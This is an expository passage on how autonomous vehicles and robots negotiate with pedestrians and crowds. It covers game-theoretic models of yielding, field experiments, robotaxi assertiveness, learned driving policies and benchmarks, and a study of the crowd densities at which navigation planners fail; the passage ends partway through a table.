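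*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models an encounter between a pedestrian and a car as a game in which they take turns. In the simulations, pedestrians crossed while the car kept its speed more often when the car was autonomous, because autonomous cars tended to slow down near people anyway.

### When neither side gives way

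A real encounter lasts several seconds, and both sides can change their minds as they approach. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara, Markkula and colleagues, 2018) represents this with a model called Sequential Chicken. A pedestrian and a car move along lines of squares towards the point where their paths cross. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square or two. Moving slowly loses time, but a collision is much worse for both sides.

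The solution works backwards from the last few squares. Suppose both players are three squares from the crossing point and will collide if both come within one square of it. If both go fast, they collide immediately. If both go slowly, they are each two squares away and will collide whatever they do next. They avoid a collision only if one goes fast and the other slowly, but they have no way to agree on who does which. Each can do no better than choose roughly at random, which leaves about a 50% chance of a collision. Players rarely get that close without one yielding, because each earlier turn gives one of them a chance to yield, after which both can go fast and pass safely.

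Fox and colleagues concluded that if a car and a pedestrian can signal only through their positions, the best strategy for each must include some chance of a collision. A car following that strategy would usually get its turn without hitting anyone, because some pedestrians would yield.

No responsible operator could use such a threat on public roads. Suppose a fleet has a million of these encounters a day and doesn't yield in 0.1% of them. If 1% of pedestrians step out regardless of what the car does, because they are children, drunk or distracted, the fleet would hit about ten people a day. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) call deliberately provoking crashes unethical and warn that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated.

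### Milder deterrents

Penalties milder than a collision can also deter people from stepping out in front of the car. If stepping out leads with probability q to a penalty as bad as D waits, crossing is no longer worthwhile when qD is greater than 1. A horn blast as unpleasant as two waits would have to follow more than half the time, while a fine as bad as 50 waits would have to follow only a little more than 2% of the time. Camara and Fox also mention jets of water, but they concentrate on having the car come uncomfortably close. People tend to regard the space from about 0.45 to 1.2 metres around them as personal, and an intrusion may bother them enough to make them yield.

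When a car gets close to a pedestrian, there can be a range of distances at which only the car can prevent a collision. Camara and Fox calculate this range from the car's stopping distance and the distance it travels while the pedestrian crosses its width. For a car 2 metres wide at 10 km/h and a person walking at 1.3 metres per second, those distances are about 2.2 and 4.3 metres. If the car is between 2.2 and 4.3 metres away, the person cannot walk clear in time, but the car can still stop. Driving this close to make people yield is risky because someone could stumble or the brakes could respond late.

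Millard-Ball suggests that cities might remove crossings, fence off pavements and penalise jaywalking to keep traffic moving, which would be another way of putting the burden on pedestrians. They might instead give busy central streets to pedestrians and have cars drop passengers at the edge. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes Millard-Ball's third possibility, in which people keep driving themselves because human drivers still get through more quickly.

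### What people do in experiments

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Cooper, Lee and colleagues found that people exploited a yielding car in an online game. Each participant drove a virtual car towards a one-lane bridge 20 times, with a self-driving car coming the other way. They earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. For 18 participants, the self-driving car always backed off if they took the bridge out of turn. All but two of them took it out of turn at least once, and those who discovered that the car would yield tended to take advantage at every opportunity.

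With another 37 participants, the car honked when they forced it back, then blocked them for 18 seconds in the next round. Most of those who had pushed in stopped doing so after a few rounds. But participants were paid to hurry, faced no physical danger and were driving rather than walking. A taxi on a real street may never meet the same pedestrian again, and blocking people in return would delay its passenger and the traffic behind it.

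In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 participants each crossed 20 times in front of a real vehicle running Sequential Chicken. The small one-person vehicle was limited to 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to step on every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar proportion. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. That figure is a poor measure of how assertive people are, because the experimenters moved the vehicle's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after one lost.

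The model fitted the participants' choices best when it treated a collision as equivalent to losing only three seconds. Earlier laboratory tests with pairs of people walking towards each other had given about the same figure. In virtual reality, where the software could let the vehicle hit people, participants acted as if a collision were equivalent to losing almost unlimited time. The low figure in the vehicle experiment therefore probably reflects the safety operator on board, the very low speed and the discomfort of a close pass. The operator had to make three emergency stops, and the participants involved all said they had deliberately tested the operator. They said they would not have been so aggressive without that protection, which is what the incentive argument predicts. The experiment did not include a vehicle that always yielded, so it could not show how much the threat of being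 hit changed people's behaviour.

### How pedestrians behave around driverless cars

Some people test driverless cars by deliberately getting in their way. In September 2026, a man in Austin, Texas, stuck out a foot and jumped in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The car braked hard several times, then stopped in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on, according to the Shenzhen news site 深圳新闻网 in *美国男子伸脚、跳跃 反复逼停无人驾驶出租车* (2026). Carscoops' *PSA* (2026) warned readers not to copy him. Herger (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, recalls that Kyle Vogt, the founder of the driverless-taxi company Cruise, had a series of videos of people jumping in front of its cars. These incidents show that one person can hold up a car that always brakes, but they don't establish how often people try.

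*Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a 2022 survey of 493 people in Australia, who said they would be more willing to make risky crossings in front of driverless cars than human-driven ones. It also summarises a 2021 virtual-reality experiment by Dommes and colleagues in Versailles, in which 30 younger and 30 older people instead hesitated in front of driverless cars, setting off later and taking longer to cross. However, they accepted shorter gaps when a driverless car gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars approached in the far one. A yielding car may therefore encourage someone to walk in front of another car that won't stop.

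More recent work also suggests that pedestrians differ a good deal in how much risk they accept. *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR* (Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi, 2026) analysed virtual crossings by people in Toronto and Newcastle, in traffic that was either all driverless or all human-driven, and identified crossing styles that ranged from risk-accepting to highly cautious. In a field study in Japan, *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), 20 people decided whether to cross in front of a real autonomous vehicle that took eight seconds to reach them. Nobody crossed unsafely, though the participants knew they were in a study and three experimenters were running the test.

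There is less evidence about cyclists. Millard-Ball predicts that they will take over the lane, but that prediction comes from the game, not from observing cyclists. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) describes a test environment for such encounters.

### Courtesy and repeated encounters

Many people give way when they don't have to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes pedestrians near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who wave a patient driver through a busy crossing. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes a recurring finding that people clear space for robots and adapt to their movements. When Tech Brew (2023) took five Waymo rides in San Francisco, pedestrians and drivers kept well away from the car, apparently because they were unsure what it would do.

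Nick Chater of Warwick Business School explains such behaviour as "virtual bargaining", in which people do what they would have agreed to do given time to discuss it. On a narrow lane, for example, the driver with the shorter distance to reverse usually backs up. A pedestrian might let a car go if it has already waited for twenty people, even if the car poses no threat.

It makes a large difference if even some people pause for a waiting car. In the earlier example of a car waiting for a gap in a stream of people, at 0.3 people per square metre, only the people who don't pause would block the car.

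| Share who pause for the car | Car's average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 203 s |
| 25% | 65 s |
| 50% | 20 s |
| 75% | 5 s |

If the share of pedestrians who pause for the car falls from half to a quarter, the car's wait more than triples. The incentive to take advantage of a car that always yields can therefore matter even if not everyone acts on it. Where no walk signal gives pedestrians priority, modest courtesy could solve much of the problem.

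Repeated encounters could make pedestrians more or less courteous to autonomous cars. Pedestrians may learn that a car always stops, but they may also learn that it goes promptly when they let it. Brooks suspects that people will stop being generous if the car can't understand or acknowledge a wave.

### Signals of intent

Drivers and pedestrians often settle who goes first with a glance or a nod. A driverless car can communicate by how it moves. Camara and Fox point out in earlier work that driving close to somebody signals that they should yield, while keeping a distance signals that they can cross. Edging forward is a fairly credible signal because it takes up space, but it also leaves less room to stop.

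External lights and displays can make it clearer what the car will do. The car in *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study with pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, has a light band that blinks when the car has fully stopped. Another light around the rear-view mirror identifies the car as automated. A clear signal that the car will stop helps someone cross safely, but it also removes the doubt that would otherwise make people wait. Brooks mentions a manufacturer that made its automated test cars look like ordinary ones so that other drivers would not take advantage of them.

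A display can also mislead people about the rest of the traffic, because a message on the nearest car doesn't indicate whether a car in the next lane will stop. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) used eye tracking in virtual reality to study how displays interfere with crossing multi-lane streets. Most participants were young university students, and each crossed alone, so the results may not apply to crowds, where a signal meant for one person is visible to everyone.

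The car also has to read people's signals. Camara and Fox used 74 features, including head turns, steps and hand gestures, to label recorded crossings at a junction. Their analysis suggested that a car should drive normally until it has observed about 7 to 10 of these features, then start negotiating. Many of these features are still hard for software to recognise reliably.

### More assertive robotaxis

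Waymo has made its cars less deferential. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo product manager Chris Ludwick said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because overly passive cars become disruptive on busy streets. Passive cars can be disruptive even if nobody exploits them, so the change is not in itself evidence that people did. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) also reported abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns.

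At one crossing, a Waymo startled a pedestrian when it began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw another Waymo creep forward before someone had finished crossing. Waymo says assertiveness helps its cars blend in and makes them more predictable.

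*Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, December 2024) reported that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler had recorded more than a dozen Waymos in a week failing to stop for him at a marked crossing. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*, Waymo says that its software estimates whether a person intends to cross and that the car may not stop if cars beside it don't. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for people in a crosswalk. Philip Koopman, who researches autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said the cars should stop conspicuously, which might encourage human drivers to do the same.

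Critics object that assertive driving saves the passenger time by putting people outside the car at more risk. A car that sets off when a pedestrian is half a metre clear of its path, instead of 1.5 metres, saves about 0.8 seconds. But if she turns back for a dropped bag, she can be in its path again in 0.4 seconds instead of 1.2, and 0.4 seconds is shorter than the half-second braking delay assumed earlier. A collision would probably be slow because the car has only just started moving, but she gains nothing from the extra risk.

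Caution can put other people at risk. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports that hard braking injured test drivers at Waymo and Zoox. In Denver, a human driver rear-ended a Waymo that the company says was yielding to a pedestrian, according to *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026). Braking earlier and more smoothly could reduce both dangers without making the car yield less often.

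The cars still have close calls with people outside them. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found several problems, including close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) records a Waymo narrowly missing a toddler in a crosswalk. Readers cannot tell from these cases whether assertive settings were to blame, because cautious cars have close calls too.

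A change in driving style can itself be dangerous. A software update can make a whole fleet more assertive overnight, but pedestrians learn of the change only gradually, as they encounter the cars. Until they do, some will keep stepping out, expecting the cars to wait.

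## The case for learning crowd driving from data

Every planner described so far depends on hand-made choices, such as ORCA's equal split or the penalty for a collision in the yielding game. Engineers who want cars to learn from data regard these choices as the bottleneck. Drivers edging through a busy crossing respond to glances, pushchairs and people shifting their weight, and nobody has managed to write down how they do it. These engineers believe that a system trained on enough driving will learn to negotiate this way, along with everything else in the recordings.

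A conventional planner works from a list of positions and speeds, so it cannot use anything the list leaves out, such as where a pedestrian is looking. Learning can avoid that loss, and it also lets the slow calculations be done in a data centre during training instead of on the road. A trained network can choose a movement in milliseconds, as Yao and colleagues point out, much faster than a planner that searches through combinations of paths. In 2018, *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* used a learned policy, a network that turns sensor readings directly into movements, to keep a robot from freezing.

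### Imitating human drivers

In imitation learning, each training example pairs a scene with what a human driver did over the next few seconds. The network proposes a path, and training adjusts its weights to bring that path closer to the driver's. In many systems, the network proposes dozens of paths. As in forecasting, training corrects only the path closest to the driver's, so the network can keep both "wait" and "go" among its proposals. A second component scores the proposals and picks one.

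Nobody has to define politeness for a network that learns from recordings of human drivers. If drivers usually creep forward once the last pushchair has passed, the network learns to do the same. But good drivers rarely stop two metres into a crowded crossing, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of that position. A small error can put the car there, where its next choice is likely to be worse.

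Waymo has published the best evidence on how far more data helps. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks of different sizes on a dataset of 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The drivers covered 5.6 million miles at an average of about 20 km/h, which suggests a lot of city traffic. Given five seconds of history, each network predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users together. It builds the prediction from small movements, much as a language model builds a sentence from words:

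P(everyone's future) = product, over every road user and time step, of P(next movement, given everyone's earlier movements and the scene)

The model predicts the car and the pedestrians jointly, so a predicted pedestrian can pause because the predicted car has crept forward. ORCA is also a joint model, but it assumes that each party does half of the avoiding, whereas this model learns from recordings how people give way.

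The networks' prediction error fell steadily as Baniodeh and colleagues spent more computing power, C, on training:

error = a / Cᵇ + floor

Making the best use of ten times the computing power would require a network about 4.3 times larger and 2.8 times as many training examples. Predictions for pedestrians and cyclists improved along with those for vehicles. The best networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, which makes them easier to run in a car.

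Better predictions also led to better driving in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues adapted the networks to plan for the car alone and ran them in closed-loop tests, in which the simulated car carries out each choice and the scene continues from there. A 30-second run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the definition covers both forcing and freezing. Failures fell as training grew, but the total covers all kinds of traffic and doesn't show how much the networks improved among pedestrians.

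It is unclear how well these results apply to crowds. The turning car in the first section faces a dozen pedestrians and a cyclist. The network predicts the futures of only eight road users, though it can take the others into account as part of the scene. The error also appears to approach a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited data, overlapping examples and simplified scene descriptions are responsible, but some of the remaining error could come from real unpredictability, which no amount of training would remove.

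Engineers still had to decide how assertive the car should be. At each step, the network generated 128 possible plans, and the software chose one by favoring plans that were close to the others and giving a bonus for progress. A larger bonus would make the same network push forward more. Baniodeh and colleagues tuned the bonus for each network to make them all about equally assertive.

### End-to-end driving in rare scenes

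The networks in Waymo's scaling study still took tracked positions as input. End-to-end systems start from camera images, so they can in principle learn from a turned head or a raised hand. Ordinary driving is a poor test of this ability because most of it is lane following.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo benchmark built from rare scenes. In one batch of 6.4 million miles of driving, filters and human reviewers kept only about 0.03%. The pedestrian scenes include people who are hidden by obstacles or bad weather, move suddenly, or behave unsafely toward the autonomous vehicle. The cyclist scenes include groups of riders and riders losing control.

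For each scene, a system proposes a path for the next five seconds. Human raters have already scored three possible paths out of 10, taking off two points for a safety, legal or reaction-time problem and one for needless braking or inefficiency. If the system's path is close enough to a rated path, it gets the same score. If it strays, it gets a lower score, with a minimum of 4. Across 19 entries, this score was only mildly related to average displacement error.

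Several leading entries combine imitation with reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) first trained a vision-language model to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. It then rewarded the model for paths that scored well on 479 rated scenes, which raised the model's test score from 7.91 to 7.99. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same number of rated scenes to raise its model's score from 7.89 to 8.06.

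DriveMA also froze for a reason unrelated to uncertain forecasts. After imitation training, the model output a decision to accelerate at a green light, then produced a path on which the car hardly moved. The car had been standing still, and in driving data a stationary car usually stays stationary for the next moment, so the network may have learned to keep it there. Zheng and colleagues added a reward for matching the path to the decision, and agreement between the two rose from 91% to 99%. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) identifies the same kind of mismatch in other systems.

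*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved how the network uses images. A pedestrian 40 metres ahead covers a tiny part of a camera image and can disappear when the network compresses the image. GGDriver therefore goes back to the detailed image along each path it proposes before scoring that path. It scored 8.10 in pedestrian scenes and 7.85 in cyclist scenes, up from 7.85 and 7.61 for the earlier system it builds on. The table compares GGDriver with Poutine, with a larger version of DriveMA, and with the system in *HMVLM* (2025), which learned by imitation alone.

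| System | Training | All rare scenes | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HMVLM* | Imitation | 7.74 | 7.86 | 7.39 |
| Poutine | Imitation, then reinforcement | 7.99 | 7.95 | 7.83 |
| DriveMA | Imitation, then reinforcement | 8.08 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| GGDriver | Imitation, plus a scorer trained on ratings | 8.11 | 8.10 | 7.85 |

All ten systems that Sun and colleagues compared scored lower on cyclist scenes than on pedestrian scenes. This fits the larger forecast errors for cyclists, but it doesn't prove that cyclists are inherently harder, because the two sets contain different situations.

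By this measure, the best systems are about as good as the recorded driving. On the validation scenes, the paths that Waymo's vehicles actually took scored 8.13, and Rowe and colleagues' model scored 8.12 before reinforcement learning. On the separate test scenes, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports 8.135, the highest score among published methods.

The benchmark's scoring is too lenient to show whether those systems can drive through a crowd. For a car moving at less than 5 km/h, a proposed path can be 2 metres too far forward after three seconds and still get full marks. If the raters' best path stopped at the edge of a crossing, a path that stopped 2 metres into it could score just as well. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) argues more generally that existing benchmarks are saturated and may hide failures that matter for safety.

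It is also an open-loop test, so nobody in the scene reacts to the path the system proposes. The 479 rated scenes used for reinforcement learning have the same limitation, so they can teach a model which paths raters prefer but not what a pedestrian does when the car starts to move. A newer benchmark, *nuReasoning* (2026), counts negotiation with vulnerable road users among its harder situations, but rating a scene as difficult doesn't make the test interactive.

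### Learning by trial and error in simulated crowds

To learn from people's reactions, a system needs to act and experience the result. Researchers usually do this in simulation, where a robot can collide with thousands of people without hurting anyone. The robot typically gets a reward for reaching its goal, a large penalty for a collision and smaller penalties for coming too close. It learns to maximise

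r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one. The robot can therefore learn to accept a short delay now to avoid getting trapped later.

Zhang and colleagues trained their robot this way for 12 million steps. Each run lasted at most 100 steps, so the robot tried to get through a crowd at least 120,000 times. A test driver could not gather that much experience of near-collisions, and no operator could allow near-collisions with real pedestrians.

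The robot may still learn habits that work only in the crowds it trained on. Yao and colleagues trained robots in simulation among 20 people in a 12-metre square, or 0.14 people per square metre, then allowed a fifth of the people to move at up to 2 metres per second. The success rate of SafeCrowdNav, an earlier learned planner, fell from 89% to 70%, while that of their own planner, which accounts for forecast uncertainty, fell from 97% to 87%. When people walked in tight groups instead, SafeCrowdNav succeeded 76% of the time and their planner 94%. But both planners did better when the simulated people followed a social force model instead of ORCA.

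### When the crowd is denser than in training

Density shift is a difference between the crowd densities a learned system was trained on and those it encounters in use. Zhang and colleagues studied it in a simulated arena 3 metres square. They trained each learned planner with 11 to 16 pedestrians and tested it with up to 21, so densities ranged from 1.22 to 2.33 people per square metre across training and testing. Each result in the table comes from 500 runs, and a run succeeded only if the robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

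| Planner | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' planner | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| The same planner without a cap on input slots | 96.2% | 94.8% | 25.4% | 2.0% |
| SARL | 47.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 9.8% |
| ORCA, given exact positions and speeds | 95.2% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 74.8% |

*Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018) introduced SARL, a learned planner that uses attention, a technique that gives each nearby person a weight and combines the information about them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention becomes diluted in a dense crowd. If the weights add up to 1 and the network spreads them evenly, each person gets 9% of the attention among 11 people but only 5% among 21. But SARL failed in more than half of the runs even at the lowest density, so the shift in density explains only part of its poor performance.

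ORCA is a useful comparison because it doesn't learn, so density shift can't affect it. Its success rate still fell by about 20 percentage points as the arena filled up, which means the task itself became much harder. The success rate of Zhang and colleagues' planner fell by only 10 points. Their planner stood still less than 1% of the time and reached its goal in at least 98% of runs at every density, so nearly all of its failures were collisions on the way. ORCA, by contrast, froze more often as density rose.

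Zhang and colleagues designed their planner for changing densities. Its inputs are the nearest pedestrians, in order of distance, and a few summary figures about the rest of the crowd. In training, the penalties for coming close to people shrink as more people surround the robot, so that the planner doesn't learn that every movement in a crowd is bad. Without this adjustment, the success rate with 21 people fell from 86.4% to 80.4%.

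The clearest evidence of density shift is that performance collapsed without a cap on the input slots. The network has a fixed number of slots, each holding one pedestrian's position and speed relative to the robot. The software fills empty slots with a constant that stands for "far away". No training run included more than 16 people, so the 17th slot always held that constant during training.

The problem comes from normalisation, which puts all the network's inputs on a similar scale:

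normalised input = (input − its average in training) / its standard deviation in training

Suppose "far away" is 10 metres. In training, the 17th slot always contains 10, so its average is 10, its standard deviation is zero and its normalised value is zero. (The software adds a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.) An input of zero has no effect on the network's output, so training never changes that slot's weights from their random starting values.

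If a 17th person now appears 3 metres away, the software divides −7 by a number close to zero and gets an enormous number, or the largest number it allows. The network multiplies that by its untrained weights, and the result can outweigh the information about the 16 closer people. The slots are in order of distance, so the person who causes the failure is the one furthest from the robot, and usually the least important.

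The cap prevents this by filling only as many slots as the network used in training and leaving the rest at "far away". It made no difference with up to 15 people, but it raised the success rate with 17 people from 25.4% to 94.0%. Without sorting, a slot could hold the nearest person at one moment and someone across the arena the next, and the success rate was 39% even with 11 people.

If a self-driving car's model included only a fixed number of the nearest people, it might leave out a cyclist approaching from 10 metres away, who can matter more than a dozen people standing on the pavement beside the car. Ranking people by the time until a possible collision would be safer, but the ranking would then depend on forecasts of how they will move.

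The percentages themselves don't apply to cars. At 2.33 people per square metre, neighbours on an even grid stand about 65 centimetres apart, so a car could not enter the crowd unless many people moved. The tests had no field trial and simulated a small robot among rule-controlled pedestrians, who don't get distracted or change their minds as real ones do. The highest test density was only 1.3 times the highest in training, and a car that has learned mostly from quiet streets could face a much larger change outside a stadium.

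### Simulated people who give way too readily

A learned planner will exploit whatever the simulated people do. Suppose pushing through a gap gains the robot G in saved time, a collision costs it L, and people move aside with probability y. Pushing through pays off on average if

G > (1 − y)L

If the harm of a collision is 20 times the benefit of the time saved by pushing ahead, the robot should push ahead whenever people move aside more than 95% of the time. Simulated people who follow the ORCA collision-avoidance model and can detect the robot almost always move aside. Training with them will therefore reward pushing ahead, and the robot will never learn to recognise someone who won't move. If only 70% of people on a real street move aside, the harm from pushing ahead will be, on average, six times the benefit.

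*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that SARL learned people would avoid it, and that the simulated people then took longer to reach their goals than the robot did. Yao and colleagues tested policies among people who ignored the robot. A policy trained among people who avoided the robot succeeded in 50.5% of runs, compared with 96.9% for one trained among people who ignored it.

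Many researchers therefore make the robot invisible to the simulated people during training. *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs* (2024) states that it does this to avoid an aggressive policy, and *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) gives much the same reason. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) calls this "ghost mode" and switches it off for testing, so that people react to the robot, which has learned not to depend on their reactions.

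Training a robot among people who never react to it is safer, but it gives up the main advantage that learning was supposed to have, because the robot cannot learn to negotiate with them. It learns to do all the avoiding itself, as predict-then-plan assumes it must, and may freeze in a dense enough crowd for the same reason. In the 2020 study, the robot that people could not detect took the longest routes and the most time.

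A better simulator would include some people who step aside, some who stop and some who keep walking. Driving researchers already try to make simulated vehicles more realistic. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes three kinds: vehicles that replay a recording whatever the car being tested does, vehicles that follow simple rules for speeding up and braking, and vehicles controlled by a network trained on human driving. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced rule-based traffic with learned traffic, one strong planner's score fell from 75 to 67 in difficult scenes but hardly changed in ordinary ones. Pedestrians can move in more ways than vehicles, so the choice of how to simulate them may matter even more.

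Pedestrian models learned from data would still depend on the recordings used to train them. *Learning Strategies For Successful Crowd Navigation* (2024) questions whether people's behaviour towards one another predicts how they will treat a robot, and argues for collecting data from real encounters with robots. The same doubt applies to Baniodeh and colleagues' dataset, because every car in it had a human driver. If pedestrians give way less often to a car that they know will stop, a network trained on those recordings will overestimate how often they give way to an autonomous car.

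Driverless fleets can record the missing encounters, but a car that always waits never records how people respond when it creeps forward. To learn that, its operator has to let some cars drive more assertively among real pedestrians or trust a simulation of how pedestrians would respond.

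## At what crowd density navigation methods fail

A planner that works among a few pedestrians but fails in a packed street must begin to fail at some density in between. If researchers could find that density, engineers would know which streets a vehicle could handle. In the most thorough attempt, which is also one of the oldest, Trautman and colleagues ran a robot through a university cafeteria nearly 500 times. They published the results in 2013 and expanded them in a 2015 journal article. Their planners predate modern neural networks, but the later field trials described below were smaller or compared fewer planners.

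### The cafeteria trials

The robot had to cross 6 metres of a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology at lunchtime, between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Usually five to thirty diners were there, often crossing one another's paths. Signs at the doors warned them about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave around it. At its top speed of 0.3 metres per second, the robot needed at least 20 seconds to cross. Overhead cameras tracked the diners.

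Over about three months, the researchers attempted around 800 runs and kept 488. The robot used a predict-then-plan method in 126 of these, a joint model in 197, and a reactive planner in 80. Six people drove it by remote control in the other 85. The joint model assumed a single destination for each person in 89 of its runs and allowed for several in the other 108.

A run counted as unsafe if the operator had to make an emergency stop. This happened in 63% of runs with the predict-then-plan method, 28% with the single-destination joint model and 19% with the multiple-destination one. The table breaks these figures down by average crowd density during the run. The density labels are approximate, and the counts for the lowest band are the runs left over after counting the other bands.

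| People per m² (as reported) | Predict-then-plan: unsafe | Joint model, one destination: unsafe | Joint model, several destinations: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
| Below 0.3 | 5 of 19 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 30 |
| About 0.3 | 12 of 22 | 1 of 11 | 6 of 28 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.55 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 13 |
| About 0.55 to 0.65 | 17 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
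| Approaching 0.8 | 19 of 21 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| Above 0.8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Highest band | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

At about 0.3 people per square metre and above, the predict-then-plan method was unsafe more than half the time. It often found no path through the diners and crept along the walls instead, but the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting the walls. Some of the failures therefore came from the shape of the room. In an open square, the same planner might have made long detours without an emergency stop.

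The overall percentages exaggerate the joint models' advantage because the planners faced different mixes of crowds. The single-destination model had 36% of its runs in the lowest band, where no planner failed, while the predict-then-plan method had only 9% there. If both joint models had faced the predict-then-plan method's mix of densities and failed at their own rates in each band, they would have been unsafe in about 42% and 32% of runs. The best planner was therefore about twice as safe as the predict-then-plan method, rather than more than three times. It still did better than that method in all five bands above the lowest, up to a density of about 0.8.

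The reactive planner had no unsafe runs because it stopped whenever every other speed looked too risky. But it made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre, and set off only once enough diners had left.

### What the cafeteria thresholds mean

The reactive planner's limit of 0.55 applies to a very simple design. The planner chose only the robot's speed along a straight line to its goal, so it could not steer around a diner who had stopped, as an ordinary dynamic window planner could. It also kept the robot still when the way was blocked, whereas the joint models kept turning the robot on the spot to look for a way through. Trautman and colleagues point out that people find a motionless robot hard to interpret, since it might be switched off or waiting for them. Some diners might have moved if they had realised that the robot was trying to pass.

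Waiting also affects the measured density. Suppose the robot stands still for a minute at 0.9 people per square metre and then crosses in 30 seconds at 0.2. The average for the run is 0.67, although the robot never moved at close to that density. A planner that waits for the crowd to thin out therefore appears to cope with denser crowds than it can move through.

The unit of density is uncertain. Trautman describes the densities as "normalized to values between 0 and 1", with 1 meaning a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd, but also gives them in people per square metre, and the two scales may not match. If all thirty diners were on the 20 square metres of floor where the robot worked, the density would be 1.5 people per square metre. A caption in the thesis describes one scene as nearing 1 person per square metre, but a portfolio page reproduced there describes the same scene as 20 people in 10 square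 metres, or 2 per square metre. If the true densities were twice the reported ones, the thresholds of 0.3, 0.55 and 0.8 would become 0.6, 1.1 and 1.6, but the ranking of the planners would stay the same.

A run could also count as unsafe even if the robot would not have hit anybody, because the operator stepped in when the robot was within a metre of something and a collision looked likely. In an evenly spread crowd, the average number of people within a metre of the robot is π times the density, or about 0.9 at 0.3 people per square metre and 2.5 at 0.8. In the denser crowds, somebody was therefore within a metre most of the time, so whether a run counted as unsafe depended largely on the operator's judgement.

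That operator was always Trautman, who had developed the joint models and presumably knew which planner was running. He also walked within a few metres of the robot, which may have made diners more careful. He tried to behave the same way in every run, but a second operator who didn't know which planner was in use would have made the comparison more convincing.

The claim that every autonomous planner failed above a density of about 0.8 rests on few runs. The best planner had only five runs in the two densest bands, all unsafe. If its true failure rate were 55%, it would have about a 5% chance of failing all five. The single-destination joint model completed 3 of 14 runs safely at those densities. The human drivers found crowds above 0.8 extremely difficult but never needed an emergency stop, so at least some of those crowds were passable.

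Trautman nevertheless concludes that the multiple-destination model performed comparably with human drivers at densities nearing 1 person per square metre. That comparison uses travel times, which exclude runs that ended in an emergency stop, and it groups all the results between 0.6 and 1.0 people per square metre because there were so few. The planner was much less likely than a human driver to reach the goal, though it took about as long when it did.

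### Replaying a recorded crowd

Real crowds differ from one run to the next, so two planners never face quite the same crowd. In 2020, Trautman and Patel avoided this problem by using the replays of the Zurich recording described earlier. The planner replaced one pedestrian at a time, and because that pedestrian had got through, at least one path was always possible. The researchers could also compare the planner's path with the pedestrian's.

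The crowd was fairly light, averaging about 0.2 people per square metre, or roughly six people, within 3 metres of the planner's position. The table covers 181 short runs of about 10 metres and 61 longer ones that followed a pedestrian's whole route. SARL is the learned planner described earlier.

| | Short runs: came within 0.21 m | Short runs: came within 0.3 m | Long runs: came within 0.21 m |
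|---|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrians | 0% | 1.6% | 5% |
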